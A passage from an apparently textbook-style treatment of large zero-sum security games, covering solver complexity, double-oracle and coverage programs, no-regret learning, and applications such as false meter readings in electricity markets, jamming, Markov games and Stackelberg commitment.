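The programs so far require the whole loss matrix as input, and even a game with a short description can have an enormous matrix. Suppose a defender has enough guards for 5 of 20 targets. Each placement of the guards is a row, so the matrix has $\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$ rows. With guards for 10 of 100 targets, it has $\binom{100}{10}$ rows, or about 17 trillion. If the attacker strikes one target, this larger matrix has 100 columns, and storing it at eight bytes per entry would take about 14 petabytes.

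An ordinary solver can handle the smaller table, which has about 310,000 entries, but no solver that has to read the whole table can handle the larger one.

### How the solving time grows

Despite Klee and Minty's slow examples, the simplex method "has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," the mathematician Sophie Huiberts says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025). Theorists wanted to know whether a better way of choosing pivots could keep the number of pivots polynomial, meaning below some fixed power of the program's size.

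If two corners of the feasible region are far apart along its edges, no choice of pivots can get from one to the other quickly. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that the distance never exceeds the number of inequalities minus the number of unknowns. For the defender's normalised program, which has $m$ unknowns and $m+n$ inequalities, this bound would be $n$ pivots. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but the weaker conjecture that the distance has a polynomial bound remained open. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI disproved the weaker conjecture too, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean.

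Huiberts concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no simplex method can run in polynomial time if it visits only exact corners. She expects little practical effect, because the smallest shape in the construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions and real simplex codes leave the exact corners by shifting the bounds or costs slightly. She and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with shifted bounds run in polynomial time.

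Interior-point methods have been known for decades to run in polynomial time. Each step solves a system of linear equations, and the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the square root of the program's size times the number of digits of accuracy required. In practice, a few dozen steps are usually enough. With ordinary elimination, each step takes time proportional to $n^3$ for a program with about $n$ unknowns and $n$ constraints.

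Faster matrix multiplication reduces this running time in theory. Emadi and Bhattacharya (2020), in *On the Characterization of Saddle Point Equilibrium for Security Games*, give $n^{2.055}$ as the best running time for a general linear program, assuming that two $n$ by $n$ matrices can be multiplied in about $n^2$ operations. That assumption is false according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), which reports that OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that arithmetic circuits cannot do better. Any running time that includes a full matrix multiplication is therefore at least about $n^{2.25}$. Solvers used in practice do not use these multiplication methods.

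### A strongly polynomial algorithm

The guarantees for interior-point methods have the same weakness as the guarantee for Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, the first polynomial-time method for linear programs. As Huiberts explains, they allow the number of arithmetic operations to grow with the number of bits needed to write down the data. Such methods are called weakly polynomial. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of unknowns and constraints, so the limit is the same whether the losses in the table have two digits or two thousand.

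Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems. For years, progress was limited to special classes of programs. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2025) covers programs with at most two non-zero entries in each row, or at most two in each column. This is of little use for games, because every entry of a shifted loss matrix is positive and the result therefore applies only when one player has at most two actions.

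*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on the same day as the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the algorithm is deterministic and that OpenAI formalised the key claims of the 58-page paper in Lean.

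The result applies directly to matrix games. Every coefficient in the free-value program is an entry from the table, zero, one or minus one. An $m$ by $n$ game therefore becomes a program with $m+1$ unknowns and $n+1$ constraints, however large or precise the losses are. The game can then be solved exactly in a number of operations polynomial in $m$ and $n$. Games were no easier than linear programs in general, because Adler's repeated reduction would have turned a strongly polynomial algorithm for games into one for all linear programs.

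The discovery has limited value for ordinary tables, because few people know their losses to more than a few digits. It doesn't help with the 100 targets, because $m$ itself is 17 trillion.

### The double-oracle method

Most of those 17 trillion rows are unnecessary. By the Shapley–Snow theorem, some pair of optimal strategies comes from a square block of the table, so a defender facing an attacker with 100 actions never needs more than 100 rows, but those rows are hard to find. The double-oracle method builds up a small table from actions that have proved useful. An oracle is a routine that searches all of a player's actions for the best reply to a given strategy of the opponent.

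1. Choose a few starting actions for each player and solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only these.
2. Find the attacker's best reply to the defender's strategy and the defender's best reply to the attacker's, each from the full list of actions.
3. If neither reply does better than the restricted game's value, stop. Otherwise add each reply that does better and return to the first step.

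Starting the three-target game with protect 1 against strike 1 gives the following rounds.

| Round | Defender may use | Attacker may use | Restricted value | Attacker's best reply | Defender's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protect 1 | Strike 1 | −1 | Strike 2, for 3 | Protect 1, for −1 |
| 2 | Protect 1 | Strikes 1, 2 | 3 | Strike 2, for 3 | Protect 2, for −1 |
| 3 | Protect 1, 2 | Strikes 1, 2 | $\tfrac75$ | None better than $\tfrac75$ | None better than $\tfrac75$ |

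In the first round the attacker does better by switching to target 2, so the method adds strike 2 to the table. The attacker now always uses it, and the defender's best reply is to protect target 2. Adding that row gives the 2 by 2 game solved earlier by hand. Neither player gains by switching to target 3, so the method stops without adding the third row or column.

The two best replies give the players' security levels in the full game, so we use the gap test to decide when to stop. The gap is 4 in the first two rounds and zero in the third. We can also stop early, once the gap is small enough to accept, and keep the current strategies.

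If both best replies are already in the restricted game, the gap is zero and the method stops. Otherwise, the round adds at least one action. Since the game has finitely many actions, the method always finishes. In the worst case it adds every action, which happens when the only optimal strategies use all of them. The method works well when a few actions are enough and the best replies are easy to find.

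Best replies are easy to find when the rows are assignments of guards. Suppose the defender loses $L_t$ if target $t$ is struck while unprotected and $P_t$ if it is struck while protected. When the attacker plays $w$, guarding $t$ reduces the expected loss by $w_t(L_t - P_t)$. The best of the 17 trillion rows protects the ten targets with the largest reductions, so finding it only requires comparing 100 numbers. If the rows are instead patrol routes through a city, finding the best reply can be a hard routing problem.

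### A program over coverage probabilities

If the attacker strikes one target, the defender's expected loss depends only on how likely that target is to have a guard. Let $c_t$ be this coverage probability. With $g$ guards, the defender can solve

$$\text{minimise } V \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_t - (L_t - P_t)\,c_t \le V \text{ for every target } t, \quad \sum_t c_t = g, \quad 0 \le c_t \le 1 .$$

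There is one unknown for each target, plus $V$. For 10 guards and 100 targets, that is 101 unknowns, compared with 17 trillion in the original program.

In the three-target game, the constraints are $5 - 6c_1 \le V$, $3 - 4c_2 \le V$ and $1 - 2c_3 \le V$. With one guard, the coverage probabilities are the mixed strategy, so the solution is the one already found.

A second guard makes the difference visible. The three constraints now hold with equality, and the coverage probabilities must sum to 2:

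$$\frac{5-V}{6} + \frac{3-V}{4} + \frac{1-V}{2} = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \tfrac1{11}, \quad c = \left(\tfrac9{11}, \tfrac8{11}, \tfrac5{11}\right).$$

The second guard cuts the expected loss from $\tfrac75$ to $\tfrac1{11}$. But these numbers do not yet determine where the defender should send the two guards on a given day. If the guards moved independently, they might both go to target 1.

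### From coverage back to a mixed strategy

When the defender may protect any set of $g$ targets, every solution of the coverage program comes from some mixed strategy. Emadi and Bhattacharya prove the equivalent lemma for an attacker who picks a fixed number of targets, and the mathematics is the same whichever player picks.

The defender can draw the set by laying the coverage probabilities end to end as segments of a line of length $g$, drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and protecting the targets whose segments contain $u, u+1, \dots, u+g-1$. No segment is longer than 1, so no target is chosen twice, and each is chosen with probability equal to the length of its segment.

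For the two guards, the segments end at $\tfrac9{11}$, $\tfrac{17}{11}$ and 2. If $u$ is below $\tfrac6{11}$, the guards go to targets 1 and 2. Between $\tfrac6{11}$ and $\tfrac9{11}$ they go to 1 and 3, and above $\tfrac9{11}$ they go to 2 and 3. The pairs therefore have probabilities $\tfrac6{11}$, $\tfrac3{11}$ and $\tfrac2{11}$. In general, as $u$ increases, the drawn set changes at most once per segment endpoint, so 100 targets need at most 100 different sets.

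A coverage program can give the wrong value if the defender cannot combine protections freely. For example, suppose a single patrol protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An unprotected strike causes a loss of 1 at targets 1 and 3 and no loss elsewhere, and protection removes the loss. A coverage program that requires only that two targets be protected would set $c = (1, 0, 1, 0)$ and return a value of 0, but no patrol protects both targets 1 and 3. The defender does best by choosing each patrol with probability $\tfrac12$, for an expected loss of $\tfrac12$.

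Adding the constraints $c_1 = c_2$ and $c_3 = c_4$ repairs this example, but complicated patrols may need too many constraints to list. Emadi and Bhattacharya cite earlier work showing that finding the best strategy for a defender who moves first is NP-hard in general, even with a single strike, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. That work also gives polynomial-time methods for identical guards that each protect at most two targets. When the coverage program is not exact, the double-oracle method is still available if the best-reply problem can be solved.

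### Several strikes with additive losses

The attacker may also choose several targets. Emadi and Bhattacharya study a game in which the attacker strikes $k_a$ of $m$ targets and the defender protects $k_d$. The defender loses $\phi_t$ for each unprotected target $t$ that the attacker strikes, and nothing for a protected one. With $m = 100$ and $k_a = k_d = 10$, each player has about 17 trillion actions, so the table has about $3 \times 10^{26}$ entries.

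Because payoffs are additive across targets, each mixed strategy again reduces to one number per target. Let $\alpha_t$ be the probability that the attacker strikes target $t$, so that the $\alpha_t$ sum to $k_a$. The defender loses $\alpha_t\phi_t$ on average by leaving target $t$ unprotected. The defender's best reply is to protect the $k_d$ targets where this product is largest, so the attacker chooses the $\alpha_t$ to maximize the sum of the remaining $m - k_d$ products.

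In a game with two strikes, one guard and three targets with losses 5, 3 and 1, the attacker's optimal strike probabilities are $\alpha = (\tfrac35, 1, \tfrac25)$. Multiplying each loss by its strike probability gives 3, 3 and $\tfrac25$. The defender can remove one of the 3s, leaving an expected loss of $\tfrac{17}5$. To achieve these probabilities, the attacker always strikes target 2 and adds target 1 with probability $\tfrac35$ or target 3 with probability $\tfrac25$. The defender protects target 1 with probability $\tfrac45$ and target 2 with probability $\tfrac15$. The expected loss is then $\tfrac{17}5$ against strikes on targets 1 and 2 or on 2 and 3, and 2 against strikes on 1 and 3, so the gap between the attacker's and defender's guarantees is zero.

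Optimal solutions always have a similar pattern. The products are equal for the most valuable targets, here 1 and 2. Below them there may be targets that the attacker always strikes, then at most one that the attacker strikes only sometimes, and finally targets that the attacker ignores. The positions in the ordered list where the equal products stop and where the ignored targets begin determine every probability.

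An earlier algorithm by the same two researchers took time proportional to $m^2$. In their 2020 paper, they arrange the candidate solutions in a square table and show that, after each cell, the search need only move one step right or one step down. This reduces the time to proportional to $m$. No method's running time can grow more slowly than this, because any method must read all $m$ losses. This assumes the targets are already sorted by value. Sorting them takes time proportional to $m \log m$, which is still trivial for a million targets.

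The shortcut depends on additivity. If losing two power lines together causes a blackout that neither would cause alone, the expected loss depends on how often the attacker strikes both, which the separate probabilities $\alpha_t$ do not determine.

### Learning an approximate solution

For large games without such structure, we can settle for strategies with a small gap. In one family of methods, a player repeats the game and learns from the results. The player's regret is the difference between the average loss so far and the average loss of the best single action in hindsight. In a no-regret method, regret shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

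The multiplicative-weights method does this by keeping a weight for every action and playing each action in proportion to its weight. After each round, it reduces the weights of actions that would have done badly. In the three-target game, let the defender start with equal weights and halve a weight for every 2 units of loss, while the attacker always makes the best reply. The first five rounds are

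| Round | Defender's strategy | Expected loss from strikes 1, 2, 3 | Attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3.00, 1.67, 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.20, 2.60, 0.80 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.62, 0.31, 0.08) | 1.31, 1.77, 0.85 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.32, 0.64, 0.04) | 3.08, 0.44, 0.92 | 1 |
| 5 | (0.79, 0.20, 0.01) | 0.26, 2.21, 0.98 | 2 |

The defender's strategies oscillate, but their average, about (0.57, 0.32, 0.11), guarantees an expected loss of at most 1.74. The attacker struck target 1 twice and target 2 three times. These frequencies happen to be the attacker's optimal strategy, which guarantees an expected loss of at least $\tfrac75$. The gap between the two guarantees after five rounds is therefore about 0.34.

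The gap of the averages can never exceed the defender's regret. Since the attacker always makes the best reply, the defender's average loss is at least the security level of the average strategy. The best single row in hindsight loses exactly what the attacker's frequencies guarantee. If the entries span a range $R$ and the defender has $m$ actions, the right step size gives, after $T$ rounds,

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{2T}} .$$

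With $R = 6$ and $m = 3$, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 2,000 rounds, and a gap of 0.01 takes about 200,000. Each extra digit of precision requires a hundred times as many rounds, so these methods are a poor choice for precise answers. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. With 100 actions and the same range, a gap of 0.1 takes about 8,300 rounds.

This suggests how to handle 10 guards and 100 targets when the coverage program is not available. The attacker keeps a weight for each target, and the defender plays the best row against them each round. No one has to list the 17 trillion rows, and the defender's average strategy is the list of rows played.

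### First-order solvers

First-order linear programming solvers also make repeated small corrections. Each step moves the defender's strategy slightly towards lower losses against the current $w$ and the attacker's slightly towards higher losses against the current $y$, then brings both back within their constraints. A step needs one multiplication by $A$ and one by $A'$, which together take time proportional to $mn$ for a full table and less if most entries are zero. These solvers don't have to solve equations, so they need much less memory than interior-point methods and run well on graphics processors. HiGHS includes a first-order solver.

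The gap of the average strategies falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps, so each extra digit of accuracy takes ten times as many steps. Restarting periodically from the average can be much faster. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per restart, but that factor depends on the table and may be close to 1.

Diakonikolas and Kornowski study methods that access the table only through products with $A$ and $A'$. For packing programs, which have the form of the defender's normalised program with non-negative entries, they prove a lower bound on the number of products needed. The bound nearly matches the number that known algorithms use, so no method of this kind can use far fewer in the worst case. The proof constructs a hard matrix for each algorithm. If the algorithm uses too few products, its output stays orthogonal to a hidden vector, which forces a large error.

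Their accuracy is relative to the optimal sum, so a large shift magnifies errors here too. Suppose a solver's weights for the three-target game sum to 1% less than the optimum. With $k = 2$, the guaranteed loss is $3.4/0.99 - 2$, or about 1.43, just above the optimal loss of 1.4. With $k = 1{,}000$, it is about 11.5, which is more than twice the largest loss in the table, so the guarantee is useless.

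## Using the programs on real security problems

An ordinary solver can handle every table in the applications below. It is harder to decide which numbers belong in the table and whether the attacker gains what the defender loses.

### False readings in an electricity market

Esmalifalak and colleagues use the two standard programs to study an attack on electricity prices. A control centre uses meter readings to estimate the power flowing along each line of a grid, and the market bases its real-time prices on those estimates. When a line is congested, meaning it is at its limit, electricity costs more at the receiving end than at the sending end. An attacker who falsifies readings can make the congestion seem to disappear and profit from the change in prices.

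The study uses a test grid with five nodes, called buses. In the day-ahead market, the line from bus 5 to bus 4 is at its limit of 240 MW, and a megawatt-hour costs 20 dollars at bus 5 and 35 dollars at bus 4. The 15-dollar difference is the congestion charge. The attacker buys 100 MW at bus 5 and sells it at bus 4. If false readings lower the estimated flow to 236.59 MW, the line no longer seems congested, and the real-time price becomes 30 dollars at both buses. The congestion charge falls to zero, so the attacker makes a profit of 1,500 dollars an hour.

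Four of the grid's meters, numbered 1, 4, 5 and 10, are insecure. The attacker can falsify two of them and the defender can secure two, so each player has six actions. A secured meter keeps its true reading, so if the attacker chooses meters 1 and 4 while the defender secures 1 and 5, only the reading of meter 4 changes.

To fill in the table, Esmalifalak and colleagues calculate how far the attacker can shift the estimated flow in each case without being noticed. The control centre compares every reading with the value its estimate implies and rejects data that disagree too much. The attacker therefore makes the false changes as large as possible while keeping the disagreement they add within 5 MW. The resulting shift in the estimated flow, in megawatts, is the defender's loss:

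| Secured | Attack 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 10 | 4, 5 | 4, 10 | 5, 10 | Defender's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 0 | 3.14 | 2.81 | 3.14 | 2.81 | 4.84 | 0 |
| 1, 5 | 1.17 | 0 | 2.81 | 1.17 | 5 | 2.81 | 0.094 |
| 1, 10 | 1.17 | 3.14 | 0 | 5 | 1.17 | 3.14 | 0.26 |
| 4, 5 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 4.43 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0.262 |
| 4, 10 | 1.28 | 5.35 | 1.28 | 3.14 | 0 | 3.14 | 0.035 |
| 5, 10 | 3.21 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.35 |
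| Attacker's probability | 0.556 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.333 | |

The smallest row maximum is 3.21 and the largest column minimum is 0, so the game has no pure saddle point. The zeros on the diagonal violate the study's assumption that every entry is positive, but the unshifted programs still work because every row contains a positive entry and no entry is negative. The value is about 1.92 MW, so randomising cuts the guaranteed maximum by 40%. With the rounded probabilities in the table, the gap is about 0.01 MW.

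Falsified alone, meters 5 and 10 shift the estimate by 3.14 and 2.81 MW, while meters 1 and 4 shift it by only 1.28 and 1.17 MW. Adding up the probabilities of the pairs that contain each meter shows how often it is secured or attacked. The defender secures meters 5 and 10 about 71% and 64% of the time, but meters 1 and 4 only 35% and 30%. As in the two-target game, the attacker chooses the more valuable targets less often, with meters 5 and 10 in 37% and 41% of attacks and meters 1 and 4 in 59% and 63%.

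The loss from attacking several meters is not the sum of the losses from attacking each one, so the coverage program from the previous section would give the wrong answer. Falsifying meters 1 and 4 together shifts the estimate by 3.21 MW, more than the 2.45 MW total from falsifying them separately. False readings that are consistent with each other can be larger without standing out. The attacker can change meter 1 by 8.21 MW when it also changes meter 4, but by only about 6.4 MW alone. But falsifying meters 5 and 10 together shifts the estimate by 4.84 MW, less than the 5.95 MW total from falsifying them separately.

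The weakest part of the model is that it measures payoffs in megawatts. The attacker wants money, and prices change only when the estimated flow crosses the line's limit. Esmalifalak and colleagues argue that the attacker does not know the bids and generation limits, so a larger shift has a better chance of changing prices. But that justifies using megawatts only if the chance grows in proportion to the shift. If any shift were enough to change prices, all the off-diagonal entries would be equal, and the defender should secure each pair of meters a sixth of the time. The published strategy would then offer no protection, because it never secures meters 1 and 4 together and an attacker could always choose that pair.

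### Jamming a road network

In *Network Security*, Alpcan and Başar (2011) solve a larger game on a map of a rural region divided into 121 squares. An attacker jams the radio links between vehicles in one square, and the defender guards one square. The defender loses an amount equal to the traffic density of the jammed square if that square is unguarded, and gains 0.1 if it is guarded. The densities come from simulated traffic, averaged over 500 seconds.

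This is the three-target game with 121 targets. In the solution, the attacker jams a few busy squares with nearly equal probability, while the defender's probabilities for the same squares vary much more. The conditions for optimality explain the difference. If square $t$ has density $C_t$ and is worth jamming, the attacker's probability is proportional to $1/(C_t + 0.1)$, and the defender's is

$$\frac{C_t - V}{C_t + 0.1} .$$

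Suppose $V = 0.04$ and two squares have densities 0.10 and 0.05. Compared with the quieter square, the attacker jams the busier one three quarters as often, but the defender guards it four and a half times as often.

### A game for each state of the system

The players' choices in one round may change the game they face in the next. Alpcan and Başar model this with a Markov game, in which the system moves between states and each state has its own table. Their example is a computer system that is either vulnerable or not. The defender either intensifies monitoring and maintenance, called "monitor" below, or keeps them at the default level. The attacker chooses whether to attack.

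In the book, the attacker picks the rows, and the two tables have rows (−5, 10), (1, 0) and (−3, 11), (2, 0). Transposing them puts the defender on the rows:

| State and defence | Attack | No attack | Chance of being not vulnerable next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable, monitor | −5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Not vulnerable, default | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Vulnerable, monitor | −3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Vulnerable, default | 11 | 0 | 0.2 |

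A loss in the next round counts 0.3 times as much as a loss now. If we knew the value $V(s')$ of being in each state $s'$ next round, we could add the discounted future loss to every entry:

$$a_{ij}(s) + 0.3\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, i)\,V(s') ,$$

where $P(s' \mid s, i)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ when the defender plays row $i$. Solving the resulting matrix game would give the value of state $s$. Since we do not know the future values, we start with zeros, solve one game for each state, put the answers back into the formula and repeat. This method is called value iteration.

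The first round gives values of 0.625 for the non-vulnerable state and 1.375 for the vulnerable one. The second gives 0.90 and 1.65, the third gives 0.99 and 1.73, and the values settle at about 1.02 and 1.77.

Alpcan and Başar report 1.1 and 1.7 instead. Reading the transition probabilities along the rows of the printed matrices gives their numbers, but their diagram places the probabilities in the columns. The rows sum to 1.7 and 0.3, so they cannot be probability distributions. Alpcan and Başar also print the defender's linear program with its inequality reversed, which would make the program unbounded.

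Misreading the probabilities does not change the defender's strategy, which in every round is to monitor with probability 0.625 when the system is not vulnerable and 0.6875 when it is. The future loss depends only on the defender's action, so it adds the same amount to both of the attacker's columns, and the same mixture still makes them equally good. The attacker's strategy does change. With the correct probabilities, the attacker strikes 5.1% of the time when the system is not vulnerable and 11.7% when it is. With the misread ones, the figures are 9.8% and 8.9%, so the attacker would strike less often when the system is vulnerable.

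In a related model by Zhu and Başar, the next state depends on both players' actions. PRISM is a program that analyses such games, and its worked example *Intrusion Detection Policies* has two attacks and a defence against each. In the healthy state, the defender loses 1 by using the first defence against the second attack, but only 0.5 by using the second defence against the first attack, because the second defence partly works against that attack too. With one round left, the loss matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), so the defender should choose the second defence with probability $\tfrac23$.

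With two rounds left, a wrong choice may also compromise the system, which adds 1 to every loss in the last round. If the probability of a compromise after a wrong choice is 0.2, the rows become (0, 1.2) and (0.7, 0), plus a constant that doesn't affect the best strategy. The probability of choosing the second defence then falls to 0.63. If the probability of a compromise is 0.8, it falls to 0.58. The risk of a compromise adds the same expected loss to both mistakes, so the difference between them matters less.

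### Troops who may refuse to attack

In *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026) study a game in which the attacker's troops can desert. In a Colonel Blotto game, two generals divide their troops between battlefields without seeing each other's choice. This game has two battlefields, and each defending soldier can capture one attacking soldier. An attacking soldier deserts if the chance of capture seems higher than a threshold $\theta$. The defender's loss is 1 if the attacker wins both battlefields, 0 if the attacker wins one and −1 if the attacker wins neither.

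What the troops know before deciding makes a large difference. Take four attackers, two defenders and $\theta = \tfrac12$. If the troops know both generals' allocations but not which battlefield they will go to, each sees an overall capture rate of at most $\tfrac12$, and they all attack. With a row for the number of defenders on the left and a column for the number of attackers there, the losses are

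| | 0 left | 1 left | 2 left | 3 left | 4 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The defender should choose each row a third of the time, and the value is $\tfrac13$.

If the troops also know their own battlefield, and one attacker goes left while three go right against two defenders, the three face a capture rate of $\tfrac23$ and desert, so the attacker wins only the left battlefield. The last row changes in the same way, with left and right swapped. The only remaining 1 is in the middle row, and the defender can avoid it by sending both soldiers to the same side, so the value of the game falls to 0.

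Mott and colleagues prove that if $\theta$ is at least the ratio of defending to attacking troops, telling the attackers their battlefield can only help the defender, and if $\theta$ is lower, it can only hurt. They calculate the attacker's strategy with one linear program and the defender's with its dual. Both programs keep the value of the game as a free variable, so they don't need to shift the payoffs even when the value is zero, as in the second game above.

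In a third version, the troops know only the generals' mixed strategies. All the troops desert as soon as the average capture rate exceeds $\theta$, so the expected loss jumps at that point. It is no longer a weighted average of fixed table entries, and the minimax theorem doesn't apply. With two troops on each side and $\theta = 0.6$, the defender can hold the expected loss down to $-\tfrac13$, but the attacker can secure only $-\tfrac25$. Because these values differ by $\tfrac1{15}$, no pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

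### When the attacker wants something else

Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues (2013) survey the field in *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* and find that most of its security games have one attacker and one defender, and that zero-sum models are common for jamming and intrusion detection. But an attacker rarely gains exactly what the defender loses. In *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs*, Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025) study a game in which the defender points sensors so as to miss as few intruders as possible at the lowest cost, and the intruder picks a path. Treating this as a zero-sum game means counting the defender's running costs as a gain for the intruder, who may not care about them.

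If $A$ contains the defender's own losses, the inequalities $A'y \le V\mathbf 1$ in the defender's program limit the expected loss for every action the attacker might take, whatever the attacker's motives. The attacker's program depends on those motives, because it describes an opponent whose only aim is to hurt the defender.

In the three-target game, suppose that the attacker most wants to strike target 3 for its publicity. The attacker's program gives target 3 probability zero, and the defender leaves it unguarded. The attacker strikes it every time, so the program's prediction is completely wrong, but the defender loses only 1, which is less than the guaranteed maximum of $\tfrac75$.

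Guarding against every motive an attacker might have can lead to larger losses than necessary. Alpcan and Başar describe an intrusion game in which the two sides have separate payoffs. Suppose the defender's losses are those of the system above when it is not vulnerable: −5 for catching an attack, 10 for missing one and 1 for a false alarm. Suppose also that the attacker gains 1 from an undetected attack, loses 4 if caught, and gets nothing by staying away, even if the defender raises a false alarm.

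In a Nash equilibrium, the defender monitors just often enough to make attacking and staying away equally good for the attacker, which here means a probability of $\tfrac15$. The attacker in turn attacks with probability $\tfrac1{16}$. The defender's probability depends only on the attacker's payoffs, and the attacker's only on the defender's. The security strategy for the defender's own losses is to monitor with probability $\tfrac58$:

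| Monitoring probability | Expected loss if attacked | Expected loss if not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac58$ (security strategy) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| $\tfrac15$ (equilibrium strategy) | 7 | 0.2 |

Against an attacker who attacks with probability $\tfrac1{16}$, the equilibrium strategy also gives an average loss of 0.625. That is no better than the security strategy guarantees, and the equilibrium strategy risks an expected loss of 7 if the attacker behaves differently. The argument for monitoring less is that the attacker may notice the monitoring and stay away.

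### Committing first or moving at the same time

A defender who announces a monitoring probability slightly above $\tfrac15$ makes attacking unprofitable, so a rational attacker who believes the announcement stays away. The defender's expected loss is then about 0.2 instead of 0.625. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a mixed strategy and the other observes it before choosing. The benefit depends on knowing the attacker's payoffs. If an undetected attack were worth 2 to the attacker instead of 1, the attacker would attack despite the announcement, and the defender would lose 7.

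In a zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem, it does not matter whether the attacker sees the probabilities first. In other games, it can. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, with gains instead of losses, the players receive

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

where the row player's gain comes first. Row 1 is always better for the row player, so if both move at once, the column player expects it and chooses column 1, and each gains 1. But if the row player can commit to tossing a fair coin, column 2 becomes as good as column 1 for the other player. If the column player breaks the tie in the row player's favour, the row player gains 2.5 on average.

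A defender often does not know whether the attacker is watching. Los Angeles airport has used a program called ARMOR since 2007 to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals use a similar one called IRIS. Both programs assume that the attacker watches before attacking, and neither models the game as zero-sum.

Korzhyk and colleagues ask when such a defender can use the same strategy in either case. They assume the attacker strikes one target, and that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They first show that when both players move at once, the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best gain. So the defender's linear program still finds them, as long as the table contains the attacker's gains.

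To see why, let $D_t$ be what the defender gains by covering target $t$ if the attacker strikes it, and $G_t$ what the attacker loses. When the attacker strikes $t$ with probability $w_t$, covering it is worth $w_tD_t$ to the defender. Now consider a zero-sum game with the same attacker payoffs, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the attacker in that game strikes $t$ with probability proportional to $w_tD_t/G_t$, covering $t$ is worth an amount proportional to $w_tD_t$, so the same defences are best replies in both games. Because the attacker's payoffs are also the same, each equilibrium of one game corresponds to an equilibrium of the other, with the same defender strategy and a reweighted attacker strategy.

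Such a strategy can lower the gain the defender is guaranteed. In the earlier example with three equally attractive targets, where the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker, it guarantees an average gain of $\tfrac13$, while a strategy computed from the defender's own payoffs guarantees $\tfrac6{11}$.

A schedule is a set of targets that one guard can cover together. The main result is that if a guard who can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it, every strategy that is optimal when the defender commits first is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at the same time. The defender can then use such a strategy whether or not the attacker is watching. The condition holds at the airport, where each guard covers one target, but not for air marshals, who must fly out and back and so cannot cover only one of the two flights.

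A game with four targets shows how much worse the defender can do when both sides move at once than when the defender commits first. A single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker finds targets 3 and 4 unattractive. The defender gains 9 or 10 if the attacker strikes target 1 and loses 2 or 3 if the attacker strikes target 2. If the guard covers the first pair with probability $x$, the attacker expects $5 - 3x$ from target 1 and $4 - x$ from target 2. A defender who commits first chooses $x = \tfrac12$, the most coverage that still leaves target 1 as attractive as target 2, and gains 9.5. If both move at once, the defender has no reason to guard targets that the attacker never strikes, so $x = 1$. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender loses 2.

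Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random 10-target games for each of many settings. With one strike and schedules of two or three targets, the strategy for committing first was not an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and this share fell to zero as the number of schedules grew. With two or three strikes, the share was much higher, even when each guard covered a single target.

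One of their examples with two strikes explains why. The defender loses 11 from a strike on target 1 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered, so a guard there barely reduces the loss. But the guard may deter the attacker from striking there. By committing to cover target 1 with probability $\tfrac23$, the defender diverts both strikes to targets 2 and 3 and loses 5 on average. If the attacker cannot see this strategy, the guard cannot deter a strike. The defender then does better to cover only targets 2 and 3, the attacker always strikes target 1, and the average loss in equilibrium is 12.5.

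### How far wrong payoffs mislead

Even if the interests are opposed, the numbers in the table are estimates. Suppose that no entry of the estimated table $B$ differs from the true table $A$ by more than $\varepsilon$. For any pair of strategies, the expected loss is a weighted average of the entries, so it also differs by at most $\varepsilon$. If $y$ is optimal for $A$, then for every $w$

$$y'Bw \;\le\; y'Aw + \varepsilon \;\le\; V(A) + \varepsilon ,$$

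where $V(A)$ is the value of the game with table $A$. The defender can therefore hold the loss in $B$ down to $V(A) + \varepsilon$, which means $V(B) \le V(A) + \varepsilon$. Exchanging the tables gives the opposite inequality, and so

$$|V(A) - V(B)| \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

The same bound explains why value iteration converges. If the future values are wrong by at most $\delta$, the entries of each state's table are wrong by at most $0.3\delta$, and so are the new values.

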